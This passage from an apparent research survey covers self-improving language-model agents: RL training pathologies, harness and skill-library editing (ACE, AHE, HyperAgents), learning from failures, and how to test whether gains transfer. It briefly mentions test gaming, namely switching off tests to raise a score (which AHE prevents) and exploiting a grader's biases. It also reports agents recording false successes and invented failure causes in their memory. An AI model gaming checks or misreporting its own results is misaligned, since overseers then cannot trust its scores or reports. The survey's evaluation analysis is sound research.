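In another experiment, the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. GRPO would learn nothing from these, but this version gave every failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. This made the model less likely to repeat its mistakes and left more probability for other answers, including correct ones. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on the harder benchmarks. A fall in average pass@k therefore does not prove that a model has gained no abilities. But the experiment covered only one training set, and the starting model may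 still have been able to solve a problem that it failed 256 times.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from further training. Its loss is easy to confuse with forgetting or entropy collapse, but each has a different test:

| Problem | What declines | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Performance on tasks learned earlier | Repeat the old tasks |
| Entropy collapse | Variety among attempts | Compare many attempts at the same task |
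| Loss of plasticity | Speed or success in learning new tasks | Train copies from different stages of the run on the same new task |

An agent that trains in one environment after another can lose variety, forget old skills, and become slow to learn new ones. Each problem can occur without the others. For example, a model that has lost variety can still learn quickly from worked solutions, and a model that remembers all its old skills can be slow to learn new ones.

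Researchers have known about loss of plasticity for more than two decades. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it tends to appear after long training on changing data. In their experiments with images of handwritten digits, it appeared earlier in smaller networks.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern in small language models. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting token embeddings, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a throwaway copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's prediction error fell.

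The smallest model learned Vietnamese more slowly after every cycle from the second onward, while a model with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh. The training time before the decline grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power 0.83, so a model ten times larger could train for about 6.7 times as long before declining. By this estimate, a model with a billion weights would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates far beyond the largest model tested, and the measured effects were small. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Many models developed inactive units, or attention heads (parts that select information from earlier text) whose patterns were too narrow or too diffuse, but no single measure tracked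 the decline in every model.

These experiments involved predicting text, not reinforcement learning. More direct evidence comes from *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), which found that too much supervised training on worked examples left models hard to improve with reinforcement learning. The gradients, which indicate how the weights should change, were large, but the updates produced little useful change in the weights and little improvement.

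Reinforcement learning can also increase plasticity. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), some copies of a model played a game in which their rewards depended on their answers, while others received the same rewards whatever they answered. The first group later learned a new task faster than the second. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the second group, so it seems that useful feedback helped, rather than that useless feedback did harm. The advantage also appeared in a larger model, but plasticity could still decline over much longer training.

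### Remedies and their costs

**Entropy bonuses** add a reward for varied token choices. They counter entropy collapse but do not directly address forgetting or loss of plasticity. Cui and colleagues found them hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy rise sharply. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other methods. The bonus rewards variety whether or not it is useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical training runs, describes a run in which entropy stayed up but accuracy swung back and forth.

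**Raising the upper clipping limit** also aims to counter entropy collapse. The usual limit on the probability ratio is 1.2, so the training objective gives no further benefit for raising a correct token's probability from 1% to above 1.2% in one update. A limit of 1.28 moves that threshold to 1.28%. The change matters less for a token already at 90%, since its probability cannot exceed 100%.

Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens responsible for most of the entropy loss. Clip-Cov picks 0.02% of tokens at random from those with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but penalises large changes in their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

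| Method | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The targeted methods helped more, especially in the larger model. These scores measure accuracy on a single attempt, so they do not show whether the model could solve a wider range of problems. The methods need little extra computation but add settings to tune. Training with the higher upper limit eventually became unstable, and *What Broke & Why* reports a Clip-Cov run in which responses later became much too short.

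One kind of reset replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model, as ProRL does. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best answers extremely rare even while the average reward rises. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 17%, another earns 0.95 and has a probability of 50%, and many worthless answers share the rest. A small update raises the second answer's logit so much more than the best answer's that the best answer becomes less likely. With pass-or-fail rewards, the total probability of the correct answers to a single problem cannot fall in this way, so the result is most relevant to tasks with partial credit.

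A penalty tied to the starting model does not reliably prevent this. It must be weak to allow much improvement, and a weak penalty may not protect the best answers. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty at each stage while the policy keeps moving. But the starting model then no longer limits how far the policy can drift, which is dangerous when rewards are wrong. With majority voting, for example, repeated resets can lead the policy to always give a wrong majority answer.

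Resetting the reference leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it does not restore plasticity. The other kind of reset changes the weights. Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' method, reinitializes units with little activity. *When RL Fails after SFT* restores plasticity by merging an overtrained model with its base model or by resetting selected neurons. Such changes may erase useful skills, so the model should be tested on old tasks as well as new ones.

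Training on harder tasks can make a policy narrow more slowly, because it gets less practice on problems it already solves. Chen and colleagues gave the most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts and ignored those the model solved often. They also reduced the reward for correct attempts. The table compares the result with ordinary GRPO.

| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
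|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The method preserved or widened the range of problems solved but lowered single-attempt accuracy by one or two points. The large gain on AIME is uncertain because that test has only 30 problems. Stopping a related method after five passes through the data instead of 20 also recovered some of the lost range and saved computation.

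Hard tasks often need more attempts before one succeeds. In *BroRL*, Liu and colleagues continued training the ProRL model after it had levelled off, using 512 attempts per task. Its mathematics performance began improving again, while further training with 16 attempts per task made it worse.

Another option is to give the learner outside help, such as solutions from a teacher model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, showed it the teacher's solutions, and then used GRPO on a broader set of suitable problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher may have supplied new methods, so this does not show that reinforcement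 learning alone could have found them.

The best difficulty depends on the goal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that, with an equal number of attempts, problems of medium difficulty gave the best average accuracy. R-Zero's proposer also targets this range. Such problems can make a skill more reliable, but a loop that generates only these may give the solver little practice at finding solutions it almost never produces.

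## Storing new skills in notes, tools and code

An agent can also gain a skill without changing its model's weights. It saves what it has learned as a note, a tool or a piece of code, and its harness gives this back to the model on later tasks. People can read and delete the stored items. But the model must still find the right item, understand it and apply it, and any of these steps can fail.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, popularized the skill library. After completing a task, it saved the program that had worked and a description of that program. On later tasks, it searched the library for relevant programs and could call them from new ones, building complex skills from simple ones. Newer designs also store advice, prompts and the code that decides what to store.

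### Three ways to edit a harness

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduces ACE, a method that keeps a growing playbook of written advice in the model's prompt. A Generator attempts tasks, a Reflector extracts lessons from the successes and errors, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries. An ordinary program, not a language model, then merges the entries into the playbook. An agent that books flights might add an entry about checking the date format before submitting a form. ACE aims to build up detailed advice instead of compressing it into a brief summary.

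*AHE* edits much more than advice. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, put seven kinds of component in separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, long-term memory, settings for helper agents, and middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps. The starting harness has only one tool, for running shell commands. Each round runs as follows:

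1. The coding agent attempts each of 89 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous round's edits, and undoes the edits that failed.
3. A debugging agent reads the records of the attempts and reports why each task succeeded or failed.
4. An editing agent changes the files. For each edit it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
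5. The system saves the new version for the next round to test.

The editing agent cannot change the verifier, the model or the model's reasoning budget, so it cannot raise the score by switching off the tests. After ten rounds, the system returns the best-scoring version. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, but this was measured on the same 89 tasks that guided the edits.

The editing agent was much better at predicting which tasks its changes would fix than which they would break. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix did start to pass, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. It foresaw only 11% of the tasks that stopped passing, about twice the random rate.

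Useful edits can also interfere with each other. Lin and colleagues added each new component to the starting harness separately. The memory raised accuracy to 75.3%, the tools to 73.0% and the middleware to 71.9%, while the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%. Lin and colleagues suggest that several components called for the same final checks, and repeating them used up the agent's limited steps.

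AHE also uses an exploring agent to gather a few skills at the start from public material on coding agents. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that this step can import harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. The paper leaves the step out of its own comparison so that any gain must come from feedback.

In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each agent is a Python program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program. The system keeps an archive of versions and picks one as the parent of the next version. The parent's meta agent receives the code, earlier results and the number of rounds left, and may change anything in the program, including itself. The system tests the new version on a few tasks, continues to the rest if the results are good enough, and adds the version to the archive.

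A version is more likely to become a parent if it scores well and has few working descendants. A weak version can therefore still lead to a better one. In the main experiments, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and evaluating versions, and the agents could not change them.

Some of the agents wrote code to track scores and a memory to record plans. In a task that required predicting which papers a conference would accept, one agent noted in its memory that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced. It recommended combining the two.

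Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, turned off their self-editing, and had them improve an agent that grades mathematics solutions. Given the same starting agent and 50 rounds, the evolved meta agents raised its score from 0 to 0.62, while the original meta agent typically made no progress. A claim of recursive self-improvement needs this kind of evidence, but part of the gain came from correcting the answer format that had caused the starting agent to score zero. With self-editing allowed for 200 rounds, runs that began with evolved agents reached 0.64 and runs that began with the original reached 0.61, a difference that chance could explain. The earlier evolution seems to have given the agents a head start without raising the score they could eventually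 reach.

The three designs differ most in what they require before a change stays:

| Design | What it saves | What proposes changes | What makes a change stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Short entries in a playbook | The Reflector and Curator | The Curator writes an entry and a program merges it |
| AHE | Prompts, tools, middleware, skills and memory | The editing agent | The next round's results support the edit's prediction |
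| HyperAgents | Complete versions of the program | The parent's meta agent | Every evaluated version stays, but better ones have more chance of becoming parents |

### Training a model to use its library

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write and use stored skills. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), the agent begins each task by retrieving relevant skills from a library. It writes a new function that combines several software functions, then calls the new function instead of calling the others one at a time. The agent writes skills while doing a task, whereas Voyager and similar agents typically define a skill only after finishing one. It works through tasks in sequence with the library available, and its reward depends partly on the skills.

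An agent trained to keep a skill library can improve both by updating its weights, through which it learns to write and use skills, and by adding skills to the library. To find out which produced a gain, researchers would have to test the trained model with an empty library and the original model with the full one.

### Learning from failures alone

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with fixed weights can learn from tasks they cannot yet do, without successful examples to copy.

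For each model and environment, the researchers selected tasks that the model had failed in three separate attempts. They aimed for 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, 50 customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench-Verified, 80 shopping tasks in WebShop and 30 tasks on each of four websites in WebArena-Verified, though some models failed too few tasks to reach these numbers. The agent started with nothing stored and attempted the tasks in order. It could update its stored material after a failure, but after an occasional success it went straight to the next task. It never saw a score or a correct answer, and nobody told it that the attempts it was studying were failures.

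The study compared three frameworks:

- ReasoningBank writes general lessons after each attempt and retrieves relevant ones for the next task.
- SkillOpt revises a single document of instructions. It keeps a revision only if the score rises on separate validation tasks, although the agent never sees that score.
- Evo-Harness keeps general strategies and procedures for particular topics. After each batch of tasks, it adds new lessons, merges them with old ones or discards them.

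The ten models ranged from a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights to large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Not every model ran with every framework.

To measure repair, the researchers let the agent retry each failed task once, right after the update based on that failure. On WebArena-Verified, between 3.5% and 15.4% of these retries succeeded. On WebShop, which gives partial credit, the average retry scored between 2.5 and 11.8 out of 100. Some of this may be luck. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, and it still has a 10% chance of succeeding on the next attempt even if it has learned nothing.

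The researchers also tested the agents on tasks that were not in the stream, with the stored material frozen. Most agents improved little or got worse. The table gives examples from two environments, with success rates for WebArena-Verified and average scores for WebShop.

| Model | Framework | Test tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | ReasoningBank | WebArena, Reddit | 25.9 | 7.4 |
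| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | ReasoningBank | WebArena, Reddit | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ReasoningBank | WebArena, shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The Reddit test has only 27 tasks, so the first drop is from seven successes to two and the second from 15 to 13. The broader pattern is more convincing than any single row because it appeared across frameworks, models and environments, and persisted when the researchers extended the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks.

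This is partly because agents misread their failures. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps searching ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. It then stored a lesson praising the exhaustive search as a success. Human annotators reviewed the updates that Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights made with ReasoningBank in ALFWorld. They found such false successes in 41% of the updates and a wrong or invented cause of failure in 47%. Other updates turned a narrow observation into a general rule or gave harmful instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness made fewer such errors, but annotators still found false success in 21% of its ALFWorld updates and a wrong cause in 31%.

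In five combinations of model, framework and environment, Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that annotators had confirmed as correct. Repair improved modestly in all five, but in four of them the agent did no better on new tasks than it did with no lessons. They conclude that even the correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

The researchers then relaxed the rules for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Showing it the verifier's feedback helped somewhat, as did letting it return to a failed task and investigate for up to 20 more turns. Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more, since each one contains a complete working sequence of actions and a failure may reveal only one thing to avoid.

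However, the successful attempts in this comparison came from tasks that the model had solved three times out of three, and the failures from tasks it had never solved, so the tasks differed as well as the outcomes. The new tasks were not selected for difficulty, so lessons from unusually hard tasks may have suited them poorly. The result is firm evidence that these agents learn little from hard tasks they keep failing, but weaker evidence that success itself makes a lesson transferable.

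### Wrong tools and wrong skills

Agents that store only successful methods can still go wrong. In *RemoteEvolver*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that analyses satellite images. When it lacks a tool, it searches public collections of code and models, installs a candidate and checks that it runs, which means running unfamiliar code. When an outside evaluator confirms that a task succeeded, the agent turns the workflow into a skill document. It later revises, merges or retires skills according to how often they have worked.

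In one experiment, the researchers removed some of the agent's tools at the start. The table gives its accuracy on two benchmarks and the share of previously solved tasks that it failed at the final checkpoint.

| What the agent could add | Earth-Bench accuracy | Earth-Bench forgotten | OpenEarthAgent-Bench accuracy | OpenEarthAgent-Bench forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6% | – | 11.7% | – |
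| Skills | 24.3% | 0% | 21.3% | 46.7% |
| Tools | 45.7% | 16.7% | 26.6% | 46.0% |
| Both | 47.1% | 23.1% | 30.9% | 45.8% |

Most of the gain on Earth-Bench came from tools, many of which contain models that other people had trained. This differs from learning through practice, because a new tool can supply an ability that was in neither the language model nor its notes. Overall accuracy rose, but the agent failed many tasks it had previously solved, even though its weights never changed.

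Xu and colleagues give three reasons. With more tools available, the agent used irrelevant ones on simple tasks until it made a mistake or ran out of steps. It retrieved skills that looked relevant but conflicted with the new task, because the skill documents did not clearly define when the skills applied. Sometimes it retrieved the right skill but ignored part of the instructions. The paper does not measure how often each happened.

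Results were less reliable on types of task the agent had not met while collecting tools and skills. With both tools and skills added, accuracy on these tasks rose by 14.3 points on Earth-Bench and did not change on OpenEarthAgent-Bench. With skills alone, it fell by 9.1 points on OpenEarthAgent-Bench. Judging by the percentages, there were only 14 such tasks on the first benchmark and 11 on the second, so these changes amount to two tasks gained and one lost.

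### Fixation on early designs

Stored experience can also make an agent keep using an old idea. *PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a program that builds and controls a machine in a two-dimensional physics simulator. The design works in one environment but fails when physical conditions change, as when a vehicle built for rough ground has to cross ice. The agent has 20 attempts to adapt the design and gets a report from the simulator after each one. There are 144 such problems, and each has at least one working solution.

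The table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least one of two runs. ExpeL uses a memory built in the original environment and then frozen. Reflexion writes an analysis of each failure after seeing the simulator's report.

| Method | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Revision from the simulator's reports | 15.6 | 32.0 |
| ACE | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 18.8 | 24.2 |
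| ExpeL | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Reflexion | 26.6 | 35.9 |

ACE and ReasoningBank helped the smaller model but held back the larger one. Zhan and colleagues trace the problem to retrieval. In this setup, ACE retrieves experience by score, so it keeps putting an early design that partly worked back into the prompt. The agent then produces similar designs, which strengthens the pattern. Fixation on one design accounted for 47.1% of ACE's failed runs, compared with 41.0% without a memory. The difference is modest, and models often become fixated even without a memory.

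Reflexion's results suggest that written notes are useful when they address the latest failure and use evidence from the simulator. By contrast, Self-Refine, which revises a design up to five times before testing it, solved only 7.1% of the problems when using the larger model.

### Procedures that suit only one version of a task

A stored procedure may work well for one task but not for a slightly different version of it. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by counting the tokens an agent uses. An agent that has learned a reusable procedure should need fewer tokens for reasoning the next time, even if a file name or search term has changed.

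In one test, agents completed an easy task, then three unrelated tasks, and then either the first task again or a variant of it. GenericAgent's token use fell by a median of 35.2% on the same task and 29.2% on the variant, so most of the reduction carried over. For OpenClaw, another general-purpose agent, token use fell by a median of 13.1% on the same task but rose by 22.2% on the variant. After examining individual cases, Jiang and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw sometimes memorised the exact operations for a task, which didn't help once the details changed.

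Another of their tests complicates this explanation. When agents repeated a task three times and went straight on to a variant, OpenClaw's average token use fell from 1.9 million on the first attempt to 1.1 million on the third and 0.9 million on the variant. So changing a detail did not by itself make OpenClaw less efficient. Both tests used only 12 easy tasks and measured token use rather than ability. In the uninterrupted test, OpenClaw completed 96.7% of its tasks, the highest rate among the five agents.

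## Testing whether an improvement carries over to new tasks

An agent's score can rise after training even though it has learned nothing that works elsewhere. It may have fitted its training tasks, or the test may have favoured the new version. A sound test follows these steps, whether the agent trains its weights or edits its harness:

1. Save the complete agent before training, including its weights, prompts, tools, memory and sampling settings.
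2. Reserve test tasks at increasing distance from the training tasks, and use none of them to choose changes, settings or the final version.
3. Run the saved agent and the improved agent on the same test tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same token limit.
4. Repeat the whole improvement run from the saved agent with different random seeds.
5. Retest both versions on tasks that the agent could already do.

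Few studies do all of this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the agent on tasks not used in selection, 37% compared it with an alternative that had the same budget, and 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs. An AI assistant did much of the classification. In a random sample that a person classified independently, 45% tested the agent on tasks not used in selection and 14% tested the results of two or more complete runs.

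### What each step rules out

The saved agent provides the starting point for measuring improvement. For example, AHE's lead over HyperAgents on harder Farm instances came from its starting harness rather than from better generalisation. AHE's score had fallen by 0.004 during its run, while HyperAgents' had risen by 0.085.

Researchers also have to measure the agent's starting performance properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most reported lower starting scores than those from the models' developers or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model. Better answer formats, sampling temperatures and length limits could have produced the same gains without training.

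Reserved tasks guard against mistaking a lucky score for an improvement. Suppose an agent tries 99 changes to itself, none of which alters its true success rate of 50%. It tests each version on 100 tasks, so chance moves each score by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The agent keeps a change whenever the score beats the best so far. By Chen, Zhu and Zheng's formula, it keeps 4.2 changes on average and reports a gain of about 12.5 points. On fresh tasks, the expected gain is zero. The formula assumes that chance affects each version independently, but real versions often fail on the same tasks, which changes the size of the false gain.

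Testing an agent on new tasks does not show that it has improved if the grader shares the biases of the model that judged it during training. An agent that has learned to exploit those biases may also score well with a similar grader, so a program or a fixed set of correct answers makes a better final grader.

Equal computation matters because extra attempts alone can raise a score. A strict comparison also gives the starting agent as much extra computation as the improvement run used, for example to generate more answers and keep the best.

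Retesting an agent on old tasks can show whether gains on some tasks came with losses on others. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent with a general goal edited its harness and improved from 65.2% to 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, but fell from 82.0% to 77.2% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. In a run aimed at knowledge, SimpleQA accuracy rose to 88.0% and GPQA Diamond accuracy fell to 53.0%.

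Of the 90 studies, 26 claim that the improver itself got better, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng found only four that compared an earlier and a later improver using the same starting agent and the same budget. In one of the four, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The transfer experiment with HyperAgents does not meet this standard, because the task agent was moved to the new problem along with the meta agent and may have contributed to the gain.

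### Five levels of distance

SelfImprove-Bench, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, arranges its test tasks by distance from the training tasks. It has six games in three pairs:

- Farm and Combat mainly require planning. The agent decides what to plant and sell each day, or which cards to play and buy over a series of fights.
- Hero and Sweepmine mainly require reasoning. The agent infers hidden rules from demonstrations, or finds mines from numbered squares.
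- MC and Astray mainly require exploration. The agent collects resources in Minecraft, or guides a ball through a maze.

The researchers tested three methods on six games, for 18 method-task pairs, but the last level covers only HyperAgents and eight transfers between games. ACE stores written advice, AHE edits the harness, and HyperAgents rewrites its own program. The underlying model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

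| Level | Test tasks | Example for an agent trained on Farm | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | Replayed instances | The same farm again | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances | A farm with different crops | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances | A farm with more crops, more land and a longer season | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game of the same kind | Combat | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs another capability | Sweepmine | 5 of 8 |

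Eight pairs got worse on replayed instances (G0) and only two on new ones (G1), but the two levels compare different versions of the agent. G1 compares the first version with the last. G0 compares the version just before the agent first met a task with the version that replayed it later in the run, so fewer edits separate the two. A lower score at G0 is still a warning, because the agent had received feedback on that task between the two versions.

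The counts also give equal weight to small and large changes. HyperAgents' fall from 0.087 to 0.070 on replayed Hero tasks counts as much as its rise from 0.597 to 1.433 on new Combat tasks. Many of the small changes could be due to chance, because Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and MC and Astray have only five fixed evaluation tasks each.

The gains on Combat are too large to dismiss in this way. AHE rose from 0.674 to 1.427 on new instances and from 0.301 to 1.196 on harder ones, and HyperAgents rose from 0.233 to 1.314 on harder ones. Both had written a program that searches possible combat plans for one that wins with the most health left. Such a program works on any deck of cards, which probably explains why the gain held on harder instances. ACE, which could only add advice to its playbook, rose from 0.533 to 0.592 on new instances.

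Transfer between two games may depend on which game is practised first. All three methods did better on Sweepmine after practising Hero, but slightly worse on Hero after practising Sweepmine. Averaging these results into a single "reasoning transfer" score would hide the difference.

On Combat, HyperAgents scored higher after practising on random instances of medium difficulty than after practising on one fixed instance, both on new instances (1.433 against 0.772) and on harder ones (1.314 against 0.507). On Hero, practising on the fixed instance gave a slightly higher score on new instances (0.100 against 0.085) but a much lower one on harder instances (0.017 against 0.082). Testing only on new instances (G1) would therefore have made the fixed instance look like the better training schedule for Hero.

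These results cover only agents with fixed weights. *S3Gym*, which compares training an agent's weights, giving it a memory, and keeping past interactions in its context, also found that improvement depended heavily on the task and often failed to transfer.

### The headroom index

Gains in raw points are hard to compare when agents start from different scores. As *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) points out, a skill that starts lower tends to gain more points for the same effort. SelfImprove-Bench therefore measures how much of the available room for improvement, or headroom, the agent has closed:

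index = (after − before) / (reference − before)

With a reference of 1, a rise from 0.20 to 0.40 and a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 both score 25%.

On new Combat instances, ACE rose from 0.533 to 0.592 against a reference of about 1.433, so its index is 0.059 / 0.900, or 6.6%. On new Farm instances, AHE fell from 1.105 to 1.080 against a reference of about 1.179, so its index is −0.025 / 0.074, or −33.8%. AHE's fall was less than half the size of ACE's gain, but its index is about five times as large in magnitude because AHE started much closer to its reference.

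The choice of reference therefore matters a great deal. In Farm, a raw score of 1 means the agent earned as much as a simple search program that tends to plant as much as possible of a single crop. An agent that mixes crops can score above 1. Using 1 as the reference would make AHE's fall appear as a 24% gain, because the numerator and denominator would both be negative.

Xu and colleagues do not state how they set the reference, but in most cases it can be calculated from their published scores. It is 1 for four of the games, and for Farm and Combat at the training difficulty it equals HyperAgents' own final score. HyperAgents' index of 100% on those two games therefore follows from the choice of reference and does not mean that it played perfectly. On harder Farm instances, the reference works out to about 1.30, which matches no score in the main results.

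This choice explains how an index can exceed 100%. HyperAgents scored 1.191 on Farm after practising only Combat, and 1.179 after practising Farm itself. This difference of 0.012 could easily be chance, but the index makes it look like a real advantage by showing it as 109.2% against 100%.

The index has no lower limit when a score falls. AHE's score dropped from 0.903 to 0.728 on replayed MC tasks, giving an index of −179.4%. On harder MC tasks, its score dropped from 1.000 to 0.600, the largest fall in the main results. The index is undefined there because the headroom was zero, so an average of the index would leave this failure out.

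*RSIGym* (2026) uses a similar index but averages three attempts per task and fixes the reference at a perfect score of 1 on every benchmark, so competing agents don't affect the result. Small changes near a perfect score still have a large effect on the index. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 on one benchmark gives −100%, which cancels out a rise from 0.20 to 1 on another. Researchers should therefore report raw scores next to the index, and they should choose the reference before they see the results.

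### Random and wrong rewards

A fair comparison can show that training raised a score, but not that the agent learned from its rewards. To test whether it did, researchers can repeat the run with the same tasks and number of updates but with rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It scored 49.4% before this training.

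| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, but the effect depended on the model. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and wrong or random rewards left most Llama models no better or made them worse.

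Shao and colleagues argue that training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and these answers were more often correct than the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

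It is less clear how random rewards can strengthen a habit. The average advantage of every response is zero, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits increases in the probability of unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so training may shift the model toward what it was already likely to produce.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this effect is too weak to teach the model anything by itself. Contrary to the earlier results, they also find gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the gains to strong models giving few wrong answers, which leaves random rewards fewer mistakes to reinforce.

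Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that this cannot be the whole explanation. They compared two versions of an OLMo2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to add more task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so chance reinforced the same mistakes in each. When the stored responses came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. A model's gain from uninformative rewards therefore depends partly on what it has already learned but does not yet use reliably.

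The same experiment shows why one run is not enough. With responses from the earlier version, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but in its best run it rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points from coin tosses.

If random rewards produce 21.4 of the 29.1 points, only about 7.7 points seem to depend on knowing which answers are correct. This estimate is rough because the two runs may improve in different ways. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first and then declined as its reasoning in ordinary language improved, which suggests it was learning something it did not learn from random rewards.

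A random-reward control matters for self-improving agents because so many experiments use Qwen models. Absolute Zero, for instance, improved Qwen models' mathematics far more than a Llama model's. Training on the same puzzles with random rewards would show how much of the Qwen models' gain depended on the feedback from Python. For an agent that edits its harness, the equivalent control is to shuffle the feedback or accept edits at random. Only 19% of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined report a control of this kind.

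### Test problems in the pretraining data

A model's pretraining data may also include the test problems, and perhaps their solutions, which is called contamination. Contamination can distort a comparison of the agent before and after self-improvement, even though it affects both versions. The starting agent may fail to produce an answer it has memorised, for example because of the prompt's format, and training can remove that obstacle.

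*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely complete it word for word. The table shows how often each model did.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
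| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, the figure was 2.0%. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of the older material. A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a benchmark was not in the training data, because the model may have read a reworded or translated version.

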